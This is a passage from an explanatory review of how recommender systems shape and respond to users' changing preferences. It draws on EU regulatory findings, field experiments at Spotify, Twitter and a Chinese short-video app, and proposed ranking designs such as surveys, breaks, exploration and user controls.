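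As of 9 November 2026, none of these findings was final. TikTok can respond, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services before it decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Meta's case is also unresolved. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that the company has agreed to make it easier to report illegal posts on Facebook and Instagram and to appeal against removals. In a separate investigation not covered by that agreement, the Commission provisionally considers the two services excessively addictive, partly because of personalised recommendations and autoplay. Meta disputes the allegations. Like the February findings on TikTok, they concern overuse and don't establish how varied the feeds are.

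Better access to platforms' data would let outsiders check more of these claims. Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* notes that in October 2025 the Commission adopted preliminary findings on how TikTok handles researchers' requests for public data. TikTok may already have more decisive evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which described a control group of about 10% of users who did not get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok assigned people to that group at random, comparing their feeds with everyone else's would show how much the changes reduced the repetition.

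## Randomised experiments with real users

If a platform assigns people to different feeds at random, the groups start with the same tastes on average, so any later difference beyond chance comes from the feeds. Viewing records can't separate the recommender's effect from users' own choices in this way. But an experiment only measures the difference between the feeds it compares, so the result depends heavily on which feed the comparison group sees.

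### Personalised podcasts at Spotify

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) report an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the app. For two weeks in April and May 2019, the app's home screen offered each of them ten podcasts to try. For 405,401 users, a neural network picked the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The other 447,536 were offered the podcasts most popular with people of their age group, gender and country.

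Holtz and colleagues measured variety across Spotify's 13 podcast categories. For each listener, they used Shannon entropy, which is 0 if all her streams are in one category, 0.69 if she splits them evenly between two and 1.39 if she splits them evenly between four. For the population, they measured how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average mix. The table shows the effect of personalisation.

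| Measure | All streams | Streams from the home screen | Streams from elsewhere in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.9% | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Variety within each listener's streams | −11.5% | −17.7% | −3.3% |
| Differences between listeners | +6.0% | +14.0% | No clear change |

Among people who streamed at least one podcast, each person's listening was less varied on average with personalisation, but the group's listening as a whole seems to have been more varied. In simulations of retraining, by contrast, users usually became too alike. Personalisation also changed who was in this group, because the whole increase in streams came from people who would otherwise have streamed nothing. If these newcomers each tried one kind of podcast, they would lower the average even if nobody else's listening had changed. When Holtz and colleagues included everyone, average variety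 was 21% higher with personalisation, because someone who streams nothing scores 0. We can't tell from either average whether personalisation narrowed any one person's listening.

Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that the 11.5% fall isn't a causal estimate. They therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast with either list, and found that their entropy fell by 0.070. This is almost the same as the unadjusted difference of 0.071 because the method makes the strong assumption that, after adjusting for age, gender and account age, these people's listening would be as varied as the newcomers'. If people who would have found podcasts anyway have broader interests than people who needed a personal recommendation, the method overstates how much their listening narrowed.

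The number of category labels on each podcast also affects the score, because the newcomers streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each. *World's Best Parents*, for example, has four labels, so someone who streams only that podcast scores 1.39, while someone who streams one comedy podcast and one true-crime podcast, each with a single label, scores 0.69. Holtz and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall comes from people choosing podcasts with fewer labels.

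The difference between listeners is easier to explain, because everyone in the comparison group of the same age group, gender and country got the same ten podcasts. Almost any personalised list would have made people's listening less alike. Holtz and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which a recommender left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher but reduced variety across the population. They attribute the contrast partly to different algorithms and settings, and partly to measuring variety by category, whereas earlier work measured how sales were spread over products. In another 2019 field experiment, Claussen and colleagues found that personalised news reduced individual variety, even in parts of the site that weren't personalised.

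Spotify's personalised shelf also had a small effect on what people streamed from elsewhere in the app, such as the search page, so Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may change people's preferences. But in the eleven weeks after the experiment, the differences between the groups shrank quickly and some disappeared, which is evidence against a lasting change. Spotify had removed the shelf and then relaunched the personalised version for everyone, so both groups were getting the same treatment. If two weeks of personalised recommendations had permanently narrowed people's tastes, their listening should still have differed.

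However, the treatment was very mild. The ten recommendations never changed during the experiment, and Spotify hid the shelf as soon as a user streamed or followed any podcast, so no feedback loop could develop.

### Similar and mixed lists of videos

Kim and Lee (2026), in *WATCHLENS*, varied the range of recommendations directly. They built a video site for research and tested it on only 30 university students, who used it for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The home feed always drew evenly on five categories. When a student opened a video, the recommendations next to it came either from that video's category or evenly from all five. Students saw each kind of list for two days, in one order for one group and the opposite order for the other.

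The median time spent on a video was 44.8 seconds with similar recommendations and 34.0 seconds with mixed ones. The median viewing time per session was also longer with similar recommendations, at 18.0 minutes compared with 11.7. The students didn't necessarily watch more in total, because they could meet the daily minimum of 20 minutes in one long session or two short ones.

A platform that ranked by watch time would choose the similar lists, but the experiment doesn't show that the students preferred them on reflection. The students had picked the first video themselves, so a list from the same category matched what they had just chosen, while four fifths of a mixed list did not. In the two-selves model, the longer sessions could come from lasting interest or from difficulty in stopping, and Kim and Lee measured only behaviour.

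The narrow lists were also easy to leave. After watching a video, students returned to the mixed home feed 25% of the time with similar recommendations and 31% of the time with mixed ones. They left the site at about the same rate with either kind. Kim and Lee had replaced swiping with clicking so that every new video required a choice, which probably made leaving easier than on a commercial app that plays the next clip automatically.

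### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether engagement reveals what people want by surveying 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm had selected for each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

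This study compared two feeds for each person, but didn't assign anyone to use either feed for a period. The design controls well for differences between people and in whom they follow, but it can't show how using a feed changes people over time.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. The participants preferred its tweets to those in the chronological feed by only 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the ratings typically vary), a smaller difference than we would expect if people spend more time on what they want. They liked the engagement-based feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. Its political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

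Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to simulate a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and selected the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets that person had rated. The new feed was less angry, was less partisan and made people happier than the engagement-based one.

In this sample, a feed built from users' own answers would also have shown them fewer opposing political views than the engagement-based feed did. It contained fewer partisan tweets, almost entirely because it removed those by the reader's political opponents. As a result, it contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as the engagement-based feed. This counts against the idea that engagement ranking always gives people a narrower range of political views than they would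 ask for.

However, the answers may not be what people would want after careful thought. Someone could reject every hostile tweet from her opponents and still want to know what they think. Milli and colleagues point out that civil tweets from the other side may have been rare among the twenty available, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the simulated feed contained far less such hostility and no longer increased exposure to the reader's own side. They compared the tweets' political positions and emotions, not their subjects in general, so the study doesn't show whether people wanted more or less sport, music or news.

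The participants were not typical of Twitter users. They were paid to take part, 53% were between 18 and 34, and 56% were Democrats. They rated about twenty tweets one after another, which is more deliberate than scrolling but may have been tiring.

Milli and colleagues contrast their results with those of Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), who argue in *Automating Automaticity* that algorithms trained on quick, automatic behaviour copy its biases. Mullainathan, one of that paper's four researchers, also helped develop the two-selves model. Milli and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that, on Facebook, ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preferences reduced this. In their own results, from Twitter, ranking by stated preferences increased the share of content from people's own political side.

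The two results are compatible if people favour their own race or religion mostly by reflex but favour their own political side on purpose. A platform that replaced engagement with survey answers would then show users more posts from people of other races and religions, but fewer from the other political side. Milli and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, and the studies differ in platform and method.

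In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) analysed which basic human values appeared in the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and which of these the ranking amplified. They describe engagement as, at best, an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

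Users can respond only to content that a platform shows them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) argue in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that this explains the surprising result of a campaign to encourage people to go to bed.

The experiment took place on one of China's largest short-video apps, which has over 400 million daily users. The app shows a typical user about 400 videos over about 1.8 hours each day. Twenty-eight celebrities, including actors, singers, comedians and a pianist, recorded friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Most clips were less than 30 seconds long.

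From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these reminder clips for a random 10% of its users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. A higher score made a clip more likely to appear but did not guarantee it. Once a user had received one of the clips, the platform stopped boosting the others for that user. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from the treatment group and 100,000 from the rest, all of whom were active on the first day.

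In the treatment group, 18.5% of users got at least one reminder, compared with 2.3% in the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. These are averages over everyone in each group, most of whom never got a reminder.

If the reminders caused the whole difference, their effect on the people who got one because of the campaign must have been about six times that difference. Luo and colleagues estimate an increase of 93% in late-night use and 13.5% in total use for these people. The 93% is relative to an average that includes the third of the sample who never opened the app late at night, so the increase over the recipients' own usual late-night use was probably smaller. The effect is still very large for one short clip. Luo and colleagues estimate that the campaign changed no more than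 one in 400 daily recommendations, and over its eight days the share was closer to one in 3,200.

The effect on late-night use persisted after the campaign. Measured by week, it was 13.8% during the campaign, 6.9% in the following week and still 3.6% eight weeks later. The evidence for a lasting increase in total use is weaker. The increase was between 0.8% and 1.0% for six weeks, but in three of those weeks it would pass only a lenient test of statistical significance. After that, there was no clear difference.

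Several checks suggest the experiment worked as intended. The two groups had used the app equally in the week before. Among people who never opened it at night during the campaign, the two groups also used it equally, and those in the treatment group were no more likely to get a reminder. Among people who hadn't used it at night in the week before, the treatment group's late-night use was about 2% lower, though this could easily be chance. The reminders may have slightly discouraged people from starting to stay up late, but they clearly didn't get people who already stayed up late to go to bed.

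### The inaction zone

Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to the recommender having shown some users too little celebrity content. These users had few chances to respond to such content, so the system had little data for updating its estimate of their interest. The reminders featured celebrities, so people's responses to them provided the missing data. The system then recommended more celebrity videos and related content, which kept people watching.

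In their model, *θ* is the share of celebrity content that suits a user best, and *m* is the system's estimate of that share. The system sets the share in her feed equal to *m*, and the quality of the match is

1 − (*θ* − *m*)²

The better the match, the more she watches. After receiving new data, the system forms a new estimate, which on average is

(1 − *w*)*m* + *wθ*

where *w* is the weight it gives to the new data. The data are more informative, and *w* is larger, when the user has seen more of the content. But changing the feed also has a cost, such as retraining the model, so the system changes it only if the expected gain in viewing is greater than that cost. Luo and colleagues call the range of estimates for which it leaves the feed alone the inaction zone.

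Suppose the best share for a user is 40%, the system's estimate is 10%, and the system changes the feed only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than 10 percentage points. If *w* is 0.2, which might represent an ordinary week, the estimate rises to 16% and the feed stays the same. If *w* is 0.5 during a campaign, the estimate rises to 25% and the system updates the feed. The match improves from 0.91 to 0.98 and stays there after the campaign because the system has kept its new estimate.

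This can make exposure narrower than a user would like, even if her tastes haven't changed. The narrowing could also be hard to escape, because she can't like or linger on a video she is never shown. She could search for one, but only if she knows she wants it. The uncertainty bonus in bandit algorithms such as LinUCB is meant to prevent this.

In the model, though, the system stays in the inaction zone forever only if ordinary use provides no information or the system discards the data each time. In the example, if it kept the data from each ordinary week and added them up, its estimate would rise to 16%, then 20%, then 23%, and it would update the feed in the third week. Luo and colleagues allow for ordinary use that provides no information, but their model covers only three periods and doesn't show what happens as ordinary data accumulate. On an app that serves 400 videos a day, some of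 them about celebrities, a user with a strong taste for celebrity videos would probably reveal it eventually.

### Did the recommender learn a hidden taste?

The treatment group's feeds changed after the campaign, as we would expect if Luo and colleagues are right. The next table shows the relative changes for some of the 38 categories. For example, a 3.9% increase in a category that makes up 3.92% of the feed raises its share to about 4.07%.

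| Category | Share of the control group's feed | Change during the campaign | Change over the next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Anime and comics | 3.19% | +2.2% | +2.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Cars | 2.33% | −1.5% | −1.8% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.4% | −2.4% |

The shift persisted after the platform stopped boosting the reminders, which suggests the system was doing something different. But celebrity entertainment, the category the system had supposedly undersupplied, gained much less than games. Its gain over the eight weeks was one extra celebrity video in every 8,500 recommendations. Even if the whole change occurred among people who got a reminder because of the campaign, they would have received only about two extra celebrity videos a week.

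Luo and colleagues reply that the system learned about a broader taste for entertainment. They scored each category by how often it had appeared alongside celebrity content, before the experiment, in the feeds of people who liked that content. Categories with higher scores gained significantly more in the treatment group's recommendations. This pattern fits their explanation better than the size of the gain in celebrity content.

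The researchers also tested whether the effect was greatest where the system had most to learn. They divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content they had been getting, and expected the largest change in the middle, where the system had some evidence of interest but was still uncertain. The second and third groups from the top had the largest relative gains, at 1.1% and 1.7%. But none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, so the pattern may be due to chance. A larger gain among the people who saw the least celebrity content could also have fit the theory, because they had the fewest opportunities to reveal a taste for it.

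Luo and colleagues consider several other explanations:

- The clips may have persuaded people that late-night viewing was enjoyable, or attracted them as a novelty. In either case, they would expect the effect to fade soon after the campaign, and they wouldn't expect it to change recommendations across many categories.
- The clips may have acted as advertisements for celebrities. People should then have become more willing to watch celebrity videos and similar content when these appeared. In fact, the share of recommended videos that people watched rose in almost every category, and the increase was not clearly related to a category's link with celebrities.
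- Friendly messages from celebrities may have made people like the app more in general. Luo and colleagues can't rule this out, but they note that viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't choose, did not change.
- Staying up may have become a habit. They argue that a habit would lead people to repeat their old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of content changed.

Celebrity links significantly predicted which recommendations increased but not which videos people became more willing to watch. This test of advertising is weaker than it seems, because a non-significant result from only 38 categories doesn't show that there was no relationship. Luo and colleagues suggest that willingness to watch rose generally because the system got better at choosing videos within each category. That is possible, but people may also have become less selective.

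Their argument against habit doesn't cover the simple possibility that people who stayed up late once found it easier to do so again, and that the mix in their feeds changed because people watch different things at 2 a.m. The ranking model takes the time of day into account, and games and anime may be more popular at night than books and cars. The category figures are daily totals, so they can't separate a change in the recommendations at a given hour from a change in when people watched. Live-stream viewing stayed steady, which counts somewhat against this explanation, as people who stayed up later might also have watched more live streams.

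The platform could settle much of this by comparing its model's estimates of each user's interests before and after the campaign. Luo and colleagues could not directly measure how wrong those estimates were, so they inferred the update from its results. The random assignment gives good evidence that the boosted reminders increased late-night use, but it is much less certain that they did so by revealing a hidden taste.

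"Taste" may also be too generous a word. In the model, a better match means more viewing by definition, so the model can't represent a system that shows someone too much of what keeps her awake. On the two-selves account, the reminders could equally have revealed a temptation that the system hadn't yet exploited. Some people who watched late into the night had presumably intended to go to sleep, but nobody asked them about it the next day. Luo and colleagues say the effect on users' welfare remains open, and suggest combining experiments with surveys.

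### What short experiments can show about slow change

None of these experiments measured tastes directly before and after a long period on different feeds. There is more evidence on political attitudes. Participants in the Twitter study said that tweets from the engagement-based feed made them feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents than tweets from the chronological feed did. This was their reaction to individual tweets, and Milli and colleagues warn that it may not last. They cite an experiment by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in which changing how Facebook and Instagram ranked people's feeds had no significant effect on their feelings towards political opponents, measured between two weeks and three months later.

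Such results are evidence against theories in which a feed transforms people within weeks, but they are much weaker evidence about slow change. Suppose a feed that shows only topic A moves a user's taste for A a thousandth of the remaining distance towards 1 every day. A taste that starts at 0.55 will be 0.556 after two weeks, 0.59 after three months and 0.85 after three years. If tastes vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.25, an experiment would need about 25,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the change after two weeks. A two-week experiment with a few hundred people would almost certainly miss it, even though the feed would eventually have a large effect.

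Past exposure can hide a large effect, and it also complicated the experiment with YouTube bots. After ten years on the same feed, this user's taste would be 0.99, and another two weeks would change it by less than 0.001. Comparing the feed with a chronological one doesn't remove past influence either. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so its recommendations gradually shape the chronological feed too.

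Experiments on individual users also miss changes in what people post. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, writers may produce more of them, and these will reach both the treatment and control groups. The recommender itself can carry effects from one group to the other. On the Chinese video app, a model that learned from the treatment group's responses also served the control group, which could have made the measured effect smaller than the real one.

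A lasting difference in behaviour also does not prove that people have changed. When the bedtime campaign ended, a user in the treatment group might have had a new habit or taste, but the recommender also had a new record of her behaviour. Either could explain why she was still watching more at night weeks later. If the platform had then shown both groups the same unpersonalised feed for a while, any remaining difference in what they watched would have come from the users themselves.

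## Designs for users whose preferences conflict and change

A platform that accepts that clicks can mislead still has to order its posts somehow. Showing the newest first is simple, but *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Untrustworthy content also took up a 70% larger share of what they saw on Facebook, probably because the usual ranking uses quality filters as well as predicted engagement.

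The other designs keep personalised ranking and change what it learns from, what it shows or how much control users have. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from the same paper, which grew out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Public documents support some of the claims, but others rest on what participants said about private tests.

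### Asking people about individual posts

The most direct remedy for misleading clicks is to ask users about the posts they have seen. Platforms ask a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" They then train a model to predict how every user would answer about every other post, and give the predicted answer a weight in the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys.

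The predictions are not very accurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, a model like this puts two random posts in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a recommender chooses from hundreds of posts. If it picked the ten with the highest predictions out of 500, people's answers about those ten would average about half a standard deviation above the average for all 500. Weak predictions can therefore improve a feed noticeably, provided they work as well for the top posts as for the rest. Several platforms found that accuracy varied by subject, for example between cats and politics.

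In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. This shows that survey answers contain information that clicks don't, but it doesn't show that people regretted less of what they saw. An app may also ask Ana about a prank clip at night, while she is still enjoying it. Some platforms ask about the last session when the user next opens the app. Her answer then would be closer to her morning judgement, but it wouldn't identify which clips she regrets.

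Survey answers also depend on the wording. Workshop participants had often found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?". On five-point scales, people rarely choose anything below 4, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of praise in between. According to former Facebook employees, the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That survey therefore served partly to confirm a judgement the company had already made.

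Platforms can also give each post a quality score that is the same for every viewer, for instance to rank clickbait lower. This helps when clicks are misleading in the same way for nearly everyone, but the score can't distinguish Ana from someone who enjoys prank clips without regret.

Short tests can make ranking changes that favor quality look worse than they are. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above a comparison group's. Facebook found the reverse when it removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues say that platforms typically decide whether to launch a feature after one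 or two weeks, which would have been too early in both cases.

People who stay on a platform longer aren't necessarily better off. Platforms struggle to measure directly whether users are better off, because changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Surveys about particular posts or experiences are much easier to use, though they cover less of what matters.

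### Return visits as a sign of value

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to infer considered preferences from another part of the log, the times when a user returns. They build on the two-selves model and assume that a gripping session may bring a user back soon but that this effect fades quickly, while the effect of a valuable session lasts longer.

In their model, each session temporarily raises the rate at which the user visits. With the decay rates from their simulations, and taking a day as the unit of time, a session adds

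4*m* × *e*^(−4*t*) + *u* × *e*^(−*t*)

visits per day after *t* days. Here *m* is the number of extra visits that the session directly triggers through its moreishness, and *u* is the number it triggers through its value to her. The table compares a gripping session (*m* = 0.4, *u* = 0.1) with a valuable one (*m* = 0.1, *u* = 0.4).

| Effect on her visits | Gripping session | Valuable session |
|---|---|---|
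| Extra visits per day, immediately afterwards | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| Extra visits per day, one day later | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Extra visits per day, two days later | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Total extra visits triggered directly | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A platform that only counted return visits would rate these sessions equally, but the timing of those visits differs. Agarwal and colleagues use this difference to estimate two vectors for each user, one for what holds her attention and one for what she values. The software finds the vectors and decay rates that best explain her record of visits, then ranks items only by how well they match what she values.

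They prove that enough data will reveal both vectors, but only under conditions that a live feed may not meet. The two effects must fade at different speeds. The user's past sessions must include enough different kinds of content, which is a problem if her feed is already narrow. The content she sees also must not depend on when she visited before, but a recommender that updates after every visit creates that dependence.

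Agarwal and colleagues have tested the method only on data they generated from their own model. On this data, it achieved the highest possible utility, while ranking by a mixture of value and moreishness achieved only about half as much once the two conflicted even slightly. One of the tests used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that much data. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling the records of similar users, but this again assumes that people who behave alike want the same things.

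The method also assumes that whatever keeps someone coming back over a long period is what she values. If Ana opens the app every night from habit, the method could mistake her habit for value. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately leave long-term addictive behaviour out of their model. They cite evidence that value and long-term retention tend to go together, but this may be true of most users without being true of those with the worst self-control problems.

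### Breaks that the system schedules

Many apps let users set reminders to take a break. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2022) propose that the recommender learn when each user needs a break. They model fatigue rather than regret. In their model, good recommendations make a user return more often, but frequent use exhausts her interest until she stops returning. The equations come from ecology, where they describe how predators that multiply too fast run out of prey.

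Let *p* be the share of her requests that the system answers with a suggested break, and let *r* be the rate at which her use would decline without good recommendations, divided by the strength with which those recommendations draw her back. In the long run, the number of requests she makes is proportional to

1/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*/(1 − *p*))

This is highest when *p* = 1 − 2*r*, or when *p* = 0 if *r* is more than a half. The system therefore suggests the most breaks to the people its recommendations attract most strongly. The next table shows the results for *r* = 0.25. The last column, which follows from the formula, leaves out requests that led only to a suggested break.

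| Share of requests answered with a break | Requests | Items shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.38 |

At the break rate that maximizes engagement as Saig and Rosenfeld define it, this user comes back a third more often but sees a third fewer items. In their model, more breaks always mean fewer items shown. A platform that earns money from each item could earn less, even though its count of interactions rises. A user who wants to spend less time on the app might be pleased, unless she minds opening it more often.

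Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated users based on a million real film ratings from MovieLens. The method increased engagement by 5.98% compared with never suggesting a break. A rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed threshold did harm when the threshold was slightly too low, so timing matters a good deal in this model. But the simulated users followed a similar set of equations, and nobody asked real people to take these breaks. The bedtime clips on the Chinese video app suggest that real people may respond to a well-meant interruption by staying longer.

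### Making room for variety and change

None of these designs is meant to make a feed more varied, but a platform could at least find out whether its users want that. In 2023, YouTube surveyed people about problems on their homepage that day, and one possible answer was "Too few videos from new topics/channels". Asking a random sample of users this question would give a rough estimate of how many meet the second condition for a trap, which is having a narrower feed than they want.

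The simplest design against narrowing is calibration, which gives each of a user's interests the same share of the feed as it has in her record. Suppose 70% of someone's past clicks were on documentaries and 30% on prank clips, and the system uses these shares as her chances of clicking on each kind. A list of ten documentaries should then get seven clicks, while a calibrated list of seven documentaries and three prank clips should get 7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 5.8, or 17% fewer. This loss is real if she decides at random each time. But if she wants about three prank clips in every ten videos, and would tire of a list without any, the calibrated list may get more clicks.

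Calibration stops a recommender from exaggerating a user's record, but it can't correct a record that misrepresents the user. In the two-topic model where tastes move towards what people see, calibration kept a taste of 0.55 at 0.55. But if an earlier feed had already pushed that taste to 0.84, calibration would keep it at 0.84. It would also give Ana her usual share of clips that she regrets.

Exploration can add things that are missing from the record. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it on one of the largest short-video platforms, with billions of users. They reserved some places in the feed for new videos and for videos with few positive responses. Once a video had enough positive responses, it was no longer eligible for these places and had to compete like any other video.

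An ordinary A/B test can't measure what this does to the supply of videos, because if a user in the treatment group helps to discover a good video, people in the control group can see it too. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. If 5% of users were in the treatment group, for example, those users chose only from a separate 5% of the videos.

With exploration, 119% more videos got over 100 positive responses within a week, not counting the period of extra help, and 59% more got over 1,000. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed thresholds from 10,000 to 10 million. The gap in weekly successes also widened over time because creators in the treatment group made more videos that found an audience.

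This is strong evidence that exploration widens the range of videos that succeed, but each person's feed may stay as narrow as before. The system picked new videos that were similar to what the user had already watched. A fan of prank clips could get prank clips from unknown creators and never see a documentary. Su and colleagues distinguish this from exploration that helps users discover new interests, which other researchers have studied.

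Less certain recommendations often reduce engagement in the short term. Su and colleagues argue that a larger supply of successful videos makes up for this by improving users' long-term experience. To test whether supply affects experience, they removed a random part of the catalogue for some users and counted how many people were active and satisfied each day. They inferred satisfaction from predicted survey answers, so the result depends on the accuracy of the model that made those predictions.

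Exploration can also detect changes in taste, as the random tests of Huleihel and colleagues do. After each ordinary recommendation, the chance that their algorithm starts a test is

√(*V*/(*T* × *n*))

where *V* is the largest number of times that any user's taste changes, *T* is the total number of recommendations each person gets and *n* is the number of random items in a test. With 4 changes, 10,000 recommendations and 25 items per test, the tests take up about 9% of everyone's recommendations. If tastes change 16 times, they take up about 17%. Ben would benefit from having such a test soon after he tired of prank clips, but Cai, whose taste never changes, would get just as many random items. The designer also has to know *V*, or at least an upper limit on it, in advance.

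### Buttons, resets and written instructions

A platform can let people change their feeds themselves instead of inferring what they want. Most platforms at the workshop said that, apart from following accounts, only a few percent of their users use such controls. One platform had increased participation as much as tenfold by making its controls more prominent or prompting people to use them.

Default settings strongly affect which options people use. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% kept them hidden when the setting was on from the start. Neither figure shows how many people wanted the counts hidden, so a platform that treats unchanged settings as approval is again relying on revealed preference.

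Data from rarely used feedback buttons can still improve recommendations for everyone. Facebook trained a model to predict who would dislike a post, using signals such as clicks on the X in its corner. When the company added these predictions to its ranking, the "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content became 8–10% less common. However, some people report or block posts strategically to hide them from others. Platforms can limit the influence of each user's reports, but this also limits the influence of honest users.

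A feedback button helps a user only if the system gives it enough weight. If an app stopped using viewing time to choose clips, as the European Commission wants TikTok to do, Ana would no longer get more clips of one kind just because she lingered on one. But the app would also lose its main evidence about people who enjoy what they watch and never press a button.

A reset, which clears the history a recommender uses, suits a change of taste better than a conflict. If Ben had reset the simple bandit when he tired of prank clips, and then clicked on documentaries at his old rate of 30%, he would have seen about six prank clips alongside the next hundred documentaries, instead of 67 in a row. Ana would gain much less, because even if she reset her feed every morning, her clicks each night would teach the system the same thing again. A reset also discards whatever the system had learned correctly.

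Ana could say what she wants more precisely in written instructions. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes controlling recommenders in natural language. Ana could write in the morning that she wants no more than three prank clips a night. She couldn't express that combination of subject, time and limit with a button on a single post, and a recommender couldn't infer it from her log. Some participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop thought AI assistants could overcome people's reluctance to use controls, because people's needs are too varied for fixed settings. Others doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. An assistant would also need enough information about each post to apply the instruction.

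Even a system that interpreted Ana's morning instruction perfectly would have to choose between following it and granting her request for a fourth prank clip. Granting the request would make the instruction fail just when she needs it, while refusing would override something she is clearly asking for.

### Four answers to whose preferences count

The choice is harder when the recommender has helped to form the preferences. Suppose a listener likes pop and wishes she liked jazz. A music service can leave her with pop, gradually introduce her to jazz, or gradually get her interested in celebrity gossip podcasts. The table shows invented values from 0 to 10 for a year of each option.

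| What the service offers | Value to her tastes at the start | Value to the tastes she ends up with | Does she want to acquire the taste? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop | 7 | 7 | She already has it |
| Jazz | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| Celebrity gossip | 3 | 9 | No |

If the service goes by the user's initial tastes, it should leave her with pop. By her later tastes, jazz and gossip are equally good and both are better than pop, so only her preferences about her own preferences distinguish jazz from gossip. An engagement-based recommender follows her current tastes, so it would start with pop and drift towards whatever she clicked on.

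These choices also arise elsewhere in AI. In a 2024 paper on changing and influenceable reward functions, Carroll and colleagues examined methods for making AI systems do what people want when those wants can change. According to Kanwal and Tran's summary in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), each method implicitly gives priority to a different point in time. Systems that infer a person's goals by watching what she does favour her early preferences. Systems that learn from her ratings of their output favour her preferences after using them, while recommenders favour immediate engagement.

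To avoid choosing which moment's preferences to follow, Carroll and colleagues also considered requiring a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person might come to have. In the example, jazz and gossip both fail because her initial self would rather have pop. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so a system that followed it would often do nothing. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean on a service that has to put something at the top of the page.

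An advantage of relying on the user's initial self is that the recommender can't have influenced her yet, at least on a new service. But her initial tastes may reflect only what she happened to hear at school. Only her later self knows what jazz is like. Yet a recommender can win her later self's approval by changing what she approves of, as when the user who saw only topic A stopped minding. The penalty on induced preference shifts doesn't rely on the user's preferences at a single moment, but it would still treat jazz and gossip alike if they had the same values.

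### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender can't distinguish welcome changes in users' preferences from unwelcome ones without information about what they call meta-preferences, which are users' attitudes toward their own preferences. A causal analysis could show that a service gave someone a taste for jazz or gossip, but not whether she minded the change.

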